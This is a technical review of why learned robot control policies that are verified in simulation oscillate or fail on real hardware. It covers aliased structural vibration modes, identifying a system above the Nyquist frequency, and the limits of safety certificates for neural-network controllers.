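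Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, trained very small networks to control a cart-pole and a quadrotor. They ran a policy on hardware only after a statistical check showed, with 99% confidence, that it would break a safety limit in no more than 1% of simulated scenarios.

Some policies that passed testing still oscillated on the real cart-pole. One type added a learned correction to a fixed linear controller. At a control rate of 50 Hz it oscillated slightly, and at 100 Hz it settled into a sustained oscillation of constant size. A similar policy trained with a different algorithm oscillated persistently at 50 Hz and more strongly at 100 Hz. A network used without the linear controller was stable at both rates.

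Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller, which came from an approximate model of the machine. Their quadrotor results support this explanation. On the real drone, the combined policy crashed at both rates, while the network alone completed the course. In a detailed simulation that used the manufacturer's model, the combined policy did better than the network alone. So the linear controller seems to help when its model is accurate and to hurt when it isn't. These results show that something in the model was wrong, but not that the error was an unmodeled fast mode. Friction and backlash can also keep a cart-pole oscillating at a constant amplitude.

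Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hold My Beer*, trained a humanoid to carry drinks without spilling them. They ran one policy for the legs and waist at 50 Hz and another for the arms at 100 Hz. When they raised the lower-body policy to 100 Hz, the real robot oscillated more as it came to a stop, and some runs failed. They argue that higher rates make a policy more sensitive to differences between simulation and reality, particularly in the legs, which depend on foot contacts that are hard to simulate.

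They also measured the robot's motion with external cameras at 200 Hz. This is a good choice because the cameras don't rely on the robot's sensors or run at its control rate, and they can in principle capture vibrations up to 100 Hz. They may still miss small vibrations, because 0.1 mm is close to the smallest movement such cameras can resolve.

The Franka arm is the third robot with this trend, and the three are quite different. The delay from holding each command can't explain the trend, because a faster policy holds each command for less time. Fast unmodeled dynamics could explain it, because a faster policy can respond to quicker motion.

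But noise could do the same, because if a robot calculates velocity from the difference between successive angle readings, halving the interval doubles the velocity error. Training may also be worse at high rates. Cao and colleagues note that reinforcement learning works poorly there because consecutive states are nearly identical. All three studies used a newly trained policy for each rate, so the policy changed along with the rate.

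Shaking can also depend on what a policy observes. *SLIM* (2025) describes a quadruped with an arm on its back that sometimes shook violently when it stopped walking, though rarely in simulation. Most of the shaking disappeared when the team hid the arm's commands and sensor readings from the walking policy. This is consistent with a feedback loop in which the legs shook the arm, the arm's sensors registered the motion, and the policy responded by moving the legs. Removing the readings would break that loop.

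The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the change required new training, and shaking varied enough between policies that the team trained ten and kept three of the best. They also modelled neither the backlash nor the motor dynamics, and did not report the frequency of the shaking.

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) comes closer to measuring the vibration itself, comparing policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid using separate inertial sensors on the head, torso and wrist. Compared with ordinary smoothness rewards, a training method that limits abrupt actions cut the average change between successive upper-body actions from 0.25 to 0.10 and the average acceleration of the upper-body joints from 3.82 to 1.75. The sensors also recorded less rotation, including at the wrist, the part most prone to oscillation.

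The paper suggests that the smoother policy avoids bursts of motion that excite vibrations in the hardware. But it gives the root-mean-square size of the rotation, which combines the slow sway of walking with any fast vibration, so the improvement could come entirely from a steadier gait. A frequency spectrum from the same sensors, if they sampled fast enough, would show how much of the motion was vibration.

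### Machines with a known flexibility

In the clearest case of a learned policy exciting a known mode, *Bridge the Gap* (2025) tested quadruped policies on a real bridge that oscillates underfoot. The trotting policies took about four steps per second, close to the bridge's second harmonic, and excited it. All the policies tested slowed down near the middle, where the bridge moved most.

Here the frequencies of the policy and the structure are both known, and they match. But people had already set the bridge moving, so the robot was not the only source of vibration. Unlike in the example joint, the excitation came from the gait's 4 Hz rhythm, so it would have been the same at a control rate of 50 or 500 Hz.

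Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) successfully transferred a policy from simulation to a machine that vibrates. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* describes their test bench, which has three masses connected by springs, with adjustable backlash. When the driving force changes abruptly, the masses vibrate as the parts of a car's drivetrain do. Unlike the simulators in the failures above, theirs included the flexibility of the springs and the backlash. They varied the masses, damping and backlash by up to 50% during training.

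The trained networks ran on the bench every 6 ms, or about 167 times per second, with no further adjustment. In the first test, a network alone reduced the tracking error from 0.74 to 0.40. Combined with a conventional controller, it reduced the error to 0.23, compared with 0.26 for the conventional controller alone. In a second test with 50% more backlash, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.361 for the combination and 0.369 for the conventional controller. All five networks from separate training runs gave similar results.

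Flexibility alone therefore does not prevent a policy from working on a real machine after training in simulation. The remaining errors also came from effects missing from the simulator. The real system overshot more than the simulated one, which Yonezawa and colleagues attribute to actuator friction and to springs whose stiffness varies with load. The study did not include a policy trained with the springs replaced by rigid links. If such a policy had made the bench vibrate while the others calmed it, the experiment would have isolated the effect of leaving the flexible mode out of the simulator.

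### What would establish the cause

To firmly establish that a mode missing from the simulation caused a failure, an engineer needs to measure the mode, record the failure with a fast, independent sensor, and run an experiment that changes one factor at a time.

Measuring the mode requires shaking the robot over a range of frequencies and recording the response. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) gives a practical procedure for legged robots. The body is fixed with the legs free in the air, so that unknown contact forces don't distort the result. The joints then follow a chirp, a signal whose frequency rises steadily, for 20 to 60 seconds while the robot logs the response at 400 to 10,000 Hz.

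The procedure's recommended sweep stops too low to find fast modes excited by the images that a zero-order hold creates. It goes only up to half the policy's control rate, on the grounds that the policy can't excite anything faster. For a 50 Hz policy, it would stop at 25 Hz and miss the example joint's 47 Hz mode, which a 3 Hz command can excite strongly. A sweep to 100 Hz or more would find that mode, provided that the chirp goes straight to the low-level controller at a high rate and doesn't pass through the policy's own hold. The measurement should also use the pose and load in which the robot failed, since both can shift the mode.

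The recording must then show vibration at the measured frequency while the policy is running. The sensor has to sample at well over twice that frequency, and the policy shouldn't depend on it, so that a fault in the policy's sensor can't look like vibration. A small accelerometer on the link, sampled at 1,000 Hz, would work for the example joint. The start of the recording matters most, because vibration that appears before the commands become erratic may be the cause, while vibration that appears afterwards may only be a result.

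Even a perfect match in frequency could be a coincidence, so the engineer also needs to change something, such as the simulator, and see whether the failure changes. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) measured the frequency response of a robot leg and found that errors in its simulated inertia mattered more at higher frequencies. For one experiment, the team turned off the usual random variation of the leg's parameters so that only the simulator's dynamics differed between the policies. Similarly, the engineer could add the measured mode to the simulator, leave everything else alone, and run the failed policy again. If the failure appears in simulation at the same frequency as on the robot, and disappears when the mode is removed, the mode is probably the cause.

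The other option is to change the robot. Suppose the example joint is vibrating under a steady 3 Hz command from a 50 Hz policy. Increasing the vibrating mass by 10% lowers the mode from 47 to about 45 Hz, but the command's image stays at 47 Hz, so the vibration should shrink to about a fifth of its size. Raising the control rate from 50 to 52 Hz has a similar effect, because it moves the image to 49 Hz while the mode stays at 47 Hz. Neither change much affects the delay or the policy's slow behaviour, so a vibration caused by friction, noise or a torque limit would be unlikely to shrink in the same way.

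The added mass also helps distinguish forced vibration from instability. A forced vibration stays at 47 Hz, since the command sets its frequency. If the policy's feedback sustains the vibration, its frequency should drop with the mode's frequency, to about 45 Hz.

These tests take little effort compared with training a policy. They need an accelerometer, a small weight and a control loop with an adjustable rate. For the Franka arm, whose jitter is already repeatable and easy to count, they could probably settle whether a structural mode is involved.

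## What sampled data can reveal about fast dynamics

Several different machines can produce the same 50 Hz policy log, so an engineer without a fast recording may not be able to identify the missing mode by fitting a model to that log.

By the folding rule, two undamped oscillators at 3 Hz and 53 Hz that start from the same position at rest have the same position at every reading. A longer log doesn't help distinguish them, because averaging more data reduces noise but the two sets of readings are identical. Marelli and Fu (2010), in *A Continuous-Time Linear System Identification Method for Slowly Sampled Data*, note the same limitation in their fitting method, which becomes exact as the data grow, "modulo some possible aliasing ambiguity".

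### Many continuous models for one sampled model

Suppose that the state x of a linear machine changes as dx/dt = Ax, where A is a matrix. Over one sampling period T, the state is multiplied by the matrix exponential exp(AT). Even perfect readings of the whole state reveal only this product, so a machine with a different matrix B fits them equally well if

exp(AT) = exp(BT)

If an oscillator's state is its position and its velocity divided by the angular frequency, the state moves around a circle. In 20 ms, the state of the 3 Hz oscillator rotates by 21.6° and that of the 53 Hz oscillator by 381.6°, which is a full turn plus the same 21.6°.

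Each eigenvalue of A describes one component of the motion. Its real part gives the rate of growth or decay, and its imaginary part gives the angular frequency. Adding 2πi/T to an eigenvalue leaves exp(AT) unchanged. At 50 readings per second, this shift is 314 radians per second, or 50 Hz. The complex eigenvalues of a real machine come in pairs, such as +3 and −3 Hz, and the two must shift in opposite directions, so this pair can become ±53 Hz or ±47 Hz.

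*Inverse Problems for Matrix Exponential in System Identification* (Yue, Thunberg and Gonçalves, 2016) describes all the matrices A that give the same exp(AT) and calls the alternatives system aliases. If two modes fold onto exactly the same eigenvalue of exp(AT), there are even more aliases, because the samples don't determine how the motion divides between the two modes.

The shift doesn't change the decay rate, but it does change the damping ratio, which relates the decay rate to the frequency. Each of the four modes in this table would fit the example joint's position readings as its vibration dies away.

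| Frequency | Damping ratio | Amplification at resonance | Peak speed of a 0.1° vibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 Hz | 0.15 | 3 | 1.9° per second |
| 47 Hz (the real joint) | 0.010 | 50 | 29.5° per second |
| 53 Hz | 0.009 | 56 | 33.3° per second |
| 97 Hz | 0.005 | 103 | 60.9° per second |

Engineers usually convert a sampled model to a continuous one by taking the principal logarithm, which picks the slowest candidate for every mode. Here it returns a fairly well-damped 3 Hz mode that looks harmless. Checking that the fitted frequencies lie below the Nyquist frequency doesn't detect the aliasing, because the principal logarithm never returns a frequency above it.

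### Nonlinear machines

Robots are nonlinear, so no single matrix A describes them. *A Sampling Theorem for Exact Identification of Continuous-time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) extends the linear result with the Koopman operator. This operator takes any function of the machine's state, such as a joint angle or the kinetic energy, and returns that function's value a fixed time later. It is linear even when the machine is not, but it acts on a space of functions that usually has infinitely many dimensions.

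The operator has eigenfunctions, which are functions of the state that grow, decay or oscillate at a single rate. For a machine with n state variables, n suitable eigenfunctions are enough to recover the equations of motion. The theorem states that the samples determine those equations uniquely if the sampling period is shorter than

π / ω_max

where ω_max is the largest imaginary part among the n eigenvalues, in radians per second. Several sets of eigenfunctions may qualify, and the one with the smallest ω_max sets the critical period. Multiplying eigenfunctions together gives new ones at higher combined frequencies, but those don't shorten the critical period if a slower set is sufficient.

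The critical period therefore depends on the machine's fastest necessary oscillation. The signals need not be band-limited, unlike in the classical sampling theorem. For the example joint, the critical period is 10.6 ms, about half the policy's control interval.

Zeng and colleagues tested the theorem by fitting models to 1,000 simulated trajectories of 30 readings each. One system spirals into a fixed point at about 3 radians per second, so its critical period is 1.05 seconds. With readings every 1.1 seconds, the fitted model moved in almost the opposite direction to the real system at every point. This is the expected result of folding, which maps 3 radians per second to 3 − 2π/1.1, or about −2.7 radians per second.

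A more flexible model can need faster sampling than the theorem requires. For a system that settles into a steady cycle, Zeng and colleagues found that errors jumped near the critical sampling period with polynomials of degree up to 7 or 10, but at a somewhat shorter period with degree up to 13. They suggest that the larger set of polynomials includes products of eigenfunctions, and that these products have higher frequencies and so alias first. Neural networks are more flexible still, which is a reason for caution when using them.

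The theorem assumes that the whole state is measured and that the motion over one sampling period is known exactly from every starting state. It also assumes that the equations contain no commands and are smooth, which rules out the impacts of a walking robot.

The theorem's most important restriction is that it compares the real system only with alternatives that oscillate no faster. In one of the paper's examples, two variables decay without oscillating, and the critical period is unlimited. Yet a system that decays at the same rate while turning one full circle between readings would produce the same samples, and the theorem excludes it only because it oscillates faster than the real one.

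A log with 100 readings per second is fast enough to capture a joint oscillating at 47 Hz, but a joint oscillating at 53 Hz would produce the same position readings. An engineer needs information from outside the log to tell which joint produced them.

### Measuring a response above the Nyquist frequency

One useful kind of extra knowledge is the command that caused the motion. *Beyond Nyquist in Frequency Response Function Identification* (van Haren, Mirkin and colleagues, 2023) considers a machine whose commands change quickly but whose sensor is slow, which is common when the sensor is a camera. The aim is to find the frequency response G, which gives the size and timing of the machine's motion for a push at each frequency.

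If the sensor keeps only every Fth output, F different frequencies fold onto each measured one. The measured component at frequency k is then

Y(k) = (1/F) Σ G(k + fM) U(k + fM) + noise

summed over f from 0 to F − 1. U is the known input, and adding M to k moves up in frequency by one slow sampling rate. This is one equation with F unknown values of G.

The simplest solution is to design the input so that it excites only one of the F frequencies. The other terms are then zero, and G at that frequency equals FY/U. A single test can combine many such frequencies, but it leaves gaps, and filling them takes F separate tests.

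The other approach is to excite every frequency and assume that G is smooth. Van Haren and colleagues approximate G by a polynomial in a narrow window around each of the F frequencies, so neighbouring equations share the same few unknowns. The input has to vary irregularly from one frequency to the next, for example by having random phases. Otherwise, the equations would repeat the same combination of unknowns, and we couldn't solve for each one.

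They tested both methods on two rotating masses joined by a rubber band. A motor applied a torque to the first mass that changed 120 times per second, and a sensor recorded that mass's angle 30 times per second, so F was 4. The sensor's Nyquist frequency was 15 Hz, so a measurement at 7 Hz, for instance, mixed the machine's responses at 7, 23, 37 and 53 Hz.

With second-degree polynomials, each window had 301 equations and 15 unknowns, three of which were for the motion left over from the start of the test. The smoothness method recovered the dynamics above 15 Hz from 120 seconds of data, and a comparison with a separate 120 Hz recording confirmed this. The designed input also worked, but its results had more scatter and a quarter of the frequency resolution.

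The naive estimate divides the spectrum of the slowly sampled output by that of the fast input and ignores folding. It failed because the spectrum of a signal sampled at 30 Hz repeats every 30 Hz, and this repetition dominated the estimated response. An engineer who trusted the estimate would mistake copies of the machine's low-frequency behaviour for its high-frequency behaviour, which is quite different.

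Even the better method spreads some uncertainty from one frequency to its aliases. Its estimated uncertainty rose near 23 Hz and also near 7, 37 and 53 Hz, because it estimates the noise from the same slowly sampled data.

Smoothness is a poor assumption for the example joint. The frequencies in the 120-second test are 1/120 Hz apart, so a window of 301 frequencies covers 2.5 Hz, while the joint's resonant peak is only about 1 Hz wide. A second-degree polynomial can't follow a peak that rises and falls within the window.

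van Haren, Blanken and colleagues (2025), in *Local Rational Modeling for Identification Beyond the Nyquist Frequency*, replace the polynomials with ratios of polynomials, which can represent sharp peaks. They tried this on a prototype wafer stage, a machine that positions silicon wafers for chip manufacturing and has lightly damped modes. The input changed every 0.5 ms and the output arrived every 1.5 ms, for a Nyquist frequency of 333 Hz. From only 0.6 seconds of data, the new method accurately recovered resonances near 500 Hz. The polynomial method got the general shape right but missed the sharp peaks.

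*System Identification Beyond the Nyquist Frequency* (van Haren, 2025) instead assumes that the machine's response to a brief push decays exponentially and that its values at nearby times are related. The method also worked on a prototype wafer stage.

### What restores uniqueness

**Faster sensors.** For most robots, it is best to log the encoders at their full rate, often 1,000 readings per second. This assumes that nothing above the new Nyquist frequency of 500 Hz reaches the sensor and that no earlier filter has removed the vibration. However, *Aliasing of Resonance Phenomena in Sampled-Data Feedback Control Design*, a paper on aliased resonances in electromechanical machines, notes that physical limits cap the sampling frequency.

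A second sampling rate can also expose a false model. *Systems Aliasing in Dynamic Network Reconstruction* (2016) proposes fitting a model at one sampling period and checking its predictions at another. The second period must add readings at new times. Keeping every other reading of a 50 Hz log adds none, so any model that fits the full log also passes the check. Adding readings every 30 ms to those every 20 ms would distinguish a 3 Hz oscillation from a 47 Hz one, but not 47 Hz from 53 Hz, because all the readings still fall at multiples of 10 ms.

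Irregular sampling avoids such coincidences if the time stamps are accurate. Zhou (2024), in *Identification of LFT Structured Descriptor Systems with Slow and Non-uniform Sampling*, shows how to estimate the unknown parameters of a machine with known structure from slow, unevenly spaced readings.

González, van Haren and colleagues (2024) prove in *Sampling in Parametric and Nonparametric System Identification* that a test using a sum of sine waves, sampled slowly, gives an estimate that is right on average if and only if all the input frequencies stay distinct after folding and none is a multiple of the Nyquist frequency. Pushing the example joint at 3 and 47 Hz together violates this condition, while pushing it at 4, 11 and 47 Hz satisfies it. *Finite Sample MIMO System Identification with Multisine Excitation* (2025) uses the same condition for machines with several inputs and outputs.

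In simulation, González and colleagues took readings 100 times less often than is usual for their test system and found no noticeable bias in their estimates, even above the Nyquist frequency. For a fixed number of readings, slower sampling makes the test longer but doesn't necessarily make the estimates less precise.

The proof assumes that the machine is linear, that its starting motion has died out, and that the continuous input is known perfectly, with no hold in between. A real joint may not be linear. If friction distorts a 16 Hz motion, the third harmonic, at 48 Hz, appears at 2 Hz in the readings.

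A designed input also needs a fast path to the motor. The policy's held commands are not enough, because a 3 Hz command always includes a 47 Hz image in a fixed proportion and phase. Every record therefore contains the same sum of the two responses, and varying the policy's behaviour cannot separate them.

If one measured channel is known to be the derivative of another, the ratio of their amplitudes gives the frequency, so the speeds in the table distinguish all four candidates. The signs also narrow the candidates, since the velocity readings at 47 and 97 Hz have the opposite sign to those at 3 and 53 Hz.

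This works only if the velocity comes from a gyroscope or a fast loop, not from the 50 Hz positions. The engineer also has to know the channel's scale and delay. The speeds at 47 and 53 Hz differ by only 13%, so if the signs were unreliable, a modest calibration error could lead the engineer to mistake one frequency for the other.

Knowing the form of the equations can also help. González and colleagues showed that estimates of a model's parameters can converge to the true values even when some input frequencies overlap, if there are enough distinct frequencies for the number of parameters. But in their simulation, the search started within 10% of the true parameters. For the example joint, a guess that close would already rule out 3 Hz.

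Yue and colleagues consider a weaker assumption, that most entries of A are zero because each variable directly affects only a few others. They then choose the candidate with the most zeros. This can fail because a false candidate sometimes has more zeros than the true matrix.

**A known upper limit on frequency.** If no mode lies above 25 Hz, only one frequency fits the 50 Hz samples. A higher limit rules out fewer candidates. For example, a limit of 60 Hz leaves 3, 47 and 53 Hz. A range can narrow the list further. If a structural calculation puts the mode between 40 and 50 Hz, only 47 Hz remains, but this depends on the calculation being right, which we can't check from the log. Assuming a limit of 25 Hz because the log's spectrum stops there would be circular.

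### Simulators fitted to control-rate logs

Engineers often adjust a simulator until it reproduces a robot's logs, as Bronars and colleagues did for the Franka arm with readings at 50 Hz. If the simulator is rigid and the log contains an aliased vibration, the fit can only reduce the error by distorting something else, such as friction or the gains of the PD loop. If the simulator has an adjustable flexible joint, the fit may settle on the false 3 Hz mode. Testing on a held-out part of the log won't reveal the mistake, because the false mode predicts those samples too.

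Recording the commands along with the readings helps only a little in telling a fast joint from a slow one. Suppose that the commands push the structure directly and stay constant for 20 ms at a time. Without damping, joints at 3, 47 and 53 Hz that start from rest would give identical position readings under any sequence of commands. With the example's damping, the readings from the real joint and the 3 Hz joint differ slightly. At 3 Hz, the 3 Hz joint's response lags 9° further behind the command than the real joint's, equivalent to 8.5 ms of delay. An engineer who models the joint as 3 Hz and fits the unknown loop delay to the data would set the delay about 8.5 ms too short and see little sign that the model is wrong.

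A model learned directly from the log, such as a neural network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the command, does not require choosing a continuous-time model of the machine. If the control rate, the hold and the low-level gains stay the same, a good model of the samples includes the false sway and how commands affect it. A policy trained in such a model would at least encounter the feedback loop through the alias, which a rigid simulator lacks, but it would still not encounter the motion between samples.

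The model is also valid only at the sampling rate of the log. If the engineer raises the control rate to 60 Hz, the real vibration appears at 13 Hz in the sampled data, but a simulator with the fitted 3 Hz mode still shows it at 3 Hz.

Domain randomisation around the fitted mode covers a much narrower range of real frequencies than it seems. Varying the 3 Hz mode by 10% gives 2.7 to 3.3 Hz, which corresponds to a real mode between 46.7 and 47.3 Hz, a change of less than 1%. If the real mode varied by 10% as the arm changed its pose and load, the apparent frequency would range from 0 to 7.7 Hz. A team that calibrates its simulator from logs should therefore record them at the sensors' full rate, even if the policy uses only every twentieth reading.

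## What a proof about a sampled model covers

Several research groups have published certificates for neural-network controllers. A certificate is a proof that a controller keeps a stated property, such as holding a pendulum upright, for every system in a stated class. It is tempting to conclude that because a policy is proved safe in the model, the machine is safe too. That conclusion needs four premises:

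1. The proof is correct.
2. The sampled model matches the machine at the sampling instants.
3. The machine has no relevant dynamics outside the model.
4. If it does have some, the policy does not excite them.

A computer can check the proof. The remaining claims are about a physical machine, and the proof itself can't support them because it assumes the model's equations.

The example joint shows that a stability proof can be correct while the real machine is unstable. If a policy pushes gently against the joint's measured velocity, the pushes remove energy in a rigid model, so stability is easy to prove. On the real joint, if the velocity comes from a fast loop, the same pushes add energy to the 47 Hz vibration, as calculated earlier. The proof misses this because the rigid model predicts the wrong readings.

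An engineer could discover this by comparing the model's predictions with a log from the real joint. But the comparison covers only the commands and poses in the log, and it can't rule out dynamics outside the model, because several continuous-time systems can produce the same readings.

Suppose instead that the model is linear, includes the link's bending and the speed of that bending among its variables, and predicts every variable correctly at each reading. If all the variables shrink to zero at the readings, the motion between readings shrinks too, because the motion over each 20 ms interval depends only on the state at its start and the command held during it. A rigid model has no variable for the bending, so no theorem about that model can establish a limit on the bending.

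A proof can bound the commands, which helps with the last premise. It might show that the 3 Hz component of the command never exceeds an amplitude of 1 in the model. The hold then produces an amplitude of at most 0.063 at 47 Hz, and someone who knows the mode's frequency and damping can calculate the forced vibration. But once the vibration reaches the sensors, the policy reacts to readings that never occur in the model, and the bound on its commands no longer applies.

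The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with model errors. A certified performance bound holds for the particular system the engineer wrote down and does not give a probability of success in an arbitrary environment.

### Between the readings

A sampled model can be exact at every reading and still misrepresent the motion between samples. In *A Retrospective View on Sampled-Data Control Systems*, Yamamoto recalls being puzzled as a student by lectures that replaced the real feedback loop with one that existed only at the sampling instants. The article compares two controllers for a small unstable system, one designed using only the sampled model and the other designed to account for the continuous motion.

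The sampled-model design looks better at the sampling instants, but its continuous-time frequency response has a sharp peak near the Nyquist frequency. After an impulse, both controllers quickly bring the sampled output to zero, but under the sampled-model design the output swings widely between samples. A ripple at the Nyquist frequency crosses zero once per sampling interval, so every sample can fall on a crossing. With a 50 Hz policy, a 25 Hz vibration would then not appear in the policy's observations.

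Yamamoto and other researchers independently developed a remedy called lifting. The model keeps the whole curve that each signal traces during a sampling interval, instead of one number per reading. The equations still advance one interval at a time, so the usual theory of sampled systems applies. The gain at each frequency becomes the worst case over all the signals that alias to it.

A proof about a lifted model therefore covers the motion between readings. It doesn't cover dynamics missing from the continuous equations, because the lifted model is derived from those equations. If they describe a rigid joint, lifting gives the motion of a rigid joint between readings.

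### Commands shaped between the readings

A generalised hold replaces the constant output of a zero-order hold with a fixed waveform h(τ), which each new command scales up or down. If the machine follows dx/dt = Ax + Bu, its state at the next reading is

x_{k+1} = e^{AT} x_k + b u_k, where b = ∫₀ᵀ e^{A(T−τ)} B h(τ) dτ

The waveform affects the sampled model only through b. A designer can choose a waveform that gives a convenient b, but the sampled model omits its other effects on the machine.

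Suppose the command sets the acceleration of the example joint's motor, and the link beyond the motor bends at 47 Hz. With a zero-order hold, moving the motor by 1° and stopping it takes two intervals, one to accelerate and one to brake, at 2,500 degrees per second squared. A command shaped by a waveform that is +1 for 10 ms and −1 for the next 10 ms makes the same move in one interval, at 10,000 degrees per second squared. The shaped command is clearly better in the sampled rigid model, because the joint is at its target and at rest by the next reading.

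The shaped command saves one interval, but it is one cycle of a 50 Hz square wave, which is close to the link's resonance. It leaves the link ringing by about 0.44°, about a hundred times the 0.004° that remains after the two held commands.

Generalised holds attracted a lot of interest around 1990. Feuer and Goodwin (1994), in *Generalized sample hold functions*, analysed how these holds affect behaviour between samples, using the frequency domain. They concluded that the apparent benefits come with substantial drawbacks that make practical use questionable.

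One of those benefits concerned machines that first move the wrong way when pushed, because their equations have a nonminimum-phase zero. A suitable waveform can shift this zero in the sampled model. Freudenberg, Middleton and Braslavsky, in *Robustness of Zero-Shifting via Generalized Sampled-data Hold Functions*, argue that shifting it can cause difficulties unless the zero lies outside the bandwidth of the closed loop, where the wrong-way motion is too brief to matter much. Braslavsky (1995), in *Frequency Domain Analysis of Sampled-data Control Systems*, proves more generally that a machine's wrong-way motion, instability and delays make feedback design just as difficult with any hold, and that the hold can add further limits.

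### Verified policies on real carts

Before their hardware tests, Cao and colleagues checked each policy in simulated scenarios, each with a random starting state and a random sequence of sensor and actuator errors. A scenario counted as a failure if the policy broke a safety limit or earned less than a stated reward. By a standard calculation, 459 scenarios in a row without a failure are enough to claim, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of such scenarios would fail.

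For the cart-pole, the limits were 0.35 m of travel to either side, a cart speed of 2 m/s, a pole angle of 0.8 radians and a pole speed of 4 radians per second. The policies that combined a learned correction with a fixed linear controller passed with all five network sizes when the team trained them by evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights. The linear controller also had its own certificate, based on an approximate model of the machine. Even so, the combined policies the team tried on the real cart oscillated, more strongly at 100 Hz than at 50 Hz.

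The oscillation does not necessarily contradict the check, because the verified property allows the cart to rock steadily within its limits. The crashes of the combined quadrotor policy are harder to reconcile with its own check, which it had also passed.

The random errors in the scenarios were a poor substitute for missing dynamics. Cao and colleagues multiplied each sensor reading by a random factor with a spread of 5%, so the errors in angle and speed nearly vanished when the pole was upright and still. The check therefore barely tested small oscillations around that position. The errors were also independent from one step to the next, whereas the response of a flexible or loose transmission depends on both current and earlier commands.

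The team blames the oscillation on the approximate model behind the linear controller, but this doesn't explain why the oscillation was stronger at 100 Hz. They had verified each policy at the rate at which it later ran, so the stronger oscillation did not come from running a policy at an unverified rate. Either the 100 Hz policy was more sensitive to the same modelling error, or something else missing from the simulator mattered more at that rate. The network without the linear controller had passed the same check and stayed steady, so passing did not show whether a policy would oscillate.

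In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained one balancing policy in a detailed model of their cart and pendulum, and another in a linear model that left out friction and some of the rotating inertia. Both policies worked in simulation.

To compare the policies, they estimated each one's region of attraction, the set of starting states from which it eventually balances the pendulum. They simulated 40 seconds from each of 80,979 starting states. A run counted as a success if the pendulum was within 0.05 radians of upright in the final second and the cart never moved more than 0.2 m from the centre.

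| Policy trained in | Policy tested in | Successful starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified model | Simplified model | 33% |
| Simplified model | Detailed model | 20% |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 57% |

Xu and Tran concentrated their sampling around starts that had already worked, so these percentages are useful for comparing policies but aren't probabilities of success. The simplified-model policy lost nearly 40% of its successes when it was moved to the better model.

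On the real cart, that policy lost control in three of five runs. In the other two, it kept the pendulum up for more than 40 seconds, but the motor drove the cart back and forth the whole time. Each run began near the centre of the track with the pendulum upright, and Xu and Tran treat starts close to that state as safe. The better model showed a smaller margin but did not predict the failures.

The study's sensitivity analysis points to the missing cart friction, which supplies about 40% of the damping on the cart, as calculated from the study's parameter values. Friction changes the slow motion of the cart, so the study is evidence about how well a model has to match the readings but has little bearing on hidden vibrations.

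### Proofs for a whole set of machines

The standard fix is to include a bound on the modelling error in the theorem, so that the proof covers every machine whose response differs from the model's by at most a stated amount at each frequency. Engineers usually make this bound tight at low frequencies, where they know the machine well, and loose at high ones. The small-gain condition gives proofs of this kind.

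For a continuous-time model of the example joint, the bound has to be at least 50 times the model's response at 47 Hz. If the mode drifts between 42 and 52 Hz as the arm changes its pose, the bound has to be that large across the whole band.

A model sampled at 50 Hz has no frequencies above 25 Hz, so the error from omitting the fast mode folds down to a lower frequency. The sampled response calculated earlier is 3.3 times the slow bending at 3 Hz and lags it by 76°, so a sampled model that contains only the slow bending is wrong by about 320% at that frequency. If the fast mode drifts down to 42.3 Hz, the error appears at 7.7 Hz and grows to almost nine times the model's response.

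This makes it dangerous to trust the model at low frequencies, as is usually done, because the real joint would then fall outside the set and the proof would not apply to it. With a bound large enough to include the real joint, the loop could reproduce at most about 31% of a 3 Hz target and 11% of a 7.7 Hz target under the small-gain condition.

The proof still relies on an assumption about missing dynamics, now in the form of a bound that someone has to supply. By shaking the machine in several poses, an engineer can test whether its response stays within a given curve, but no test can establish that the model is missing nothing.

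### Recent certificates for neural controllers

*Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) includes a worked example with a structural vibration. A cart carries an upright steel rod with a mass on top, and the controller measures the position of the rod's tip. With the usual stiffness of steel and the paper's dimensions, the rod vibrates near 39 Hz with a damping ratio of about 0.02, not far from the example joint's values.

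The certificate uses a rigid model, in which the tip moves exactly with the cart, plus an unknown error. The set contains every machine of the form

G(s) + Δ(s)/s, with |Δ| at most 0.1 at every frequency

where G is the rigid model's response from force to position. The rigid response falls with the square of the frequency, while the allowance for error falls only in proportion to it. Relative to the model, the allowed error therefore grows, from about 12% at 1 radian per second to about twelve times the model's response at 100.

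For every machine in the set, the proof guarantees an L₂ gain of at most 0.99 from a disturbing force to the cart's position and speed. The L₂ gain compares the sizes of two signals, measured by the total of their squares over all time. After each learning step, the training program checks whether it can still prove the limit. If it can't, the program moves the network's weights to nearby values for which it can.

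The guarantee need not reduce performance much. In a pendulum example where the reward penalised only effort, unconstrained networks learned to do nothing and let the pendulum fall. The certified network stabilised it with about a tenth of the effort penalty incurred by a linear controller with the same guarantee.

Junnarkar and colleagues chose the bound of 0.1 so that the set would include the flexible rod, whose equations they already had. By the paper's values, the rod's error at resonance is also about 0.1, so the bound leaves little margin. That error is inversely proportional to the damping, so a rod with half the damping would fall outside the set.

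The proof also assumes that the controller acts continuously. In simulation, the controller held its commands constant over each time step, so according to the paper the guarantee no longer strictly applies. A proof for a 50 Hz policy would need to include this hold and the folded error.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, start instead from a discrete-time pendulum model with a 0.01-second step. They certify stability even if the torque differs from the command by up to 25% at any moment. During training, they search for states that violate the proof's conditions and train the network on them. A separate program then computes guaranteed bounds over the whole region. The certified region of angles and speeds is ten times as large as an older method's, and checking it took about an hour and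 a half.

The 25% limit on the error is an assumption, and it excludes vibration. It allows no error when the command is zero, but a bent link keeps pushing back after the command stops, so the set contains no structural mode, however small. Junnarkar and colleagues plan to extend the method to constraints that limit the error over time instead of at each moment, which could allow structural modes.

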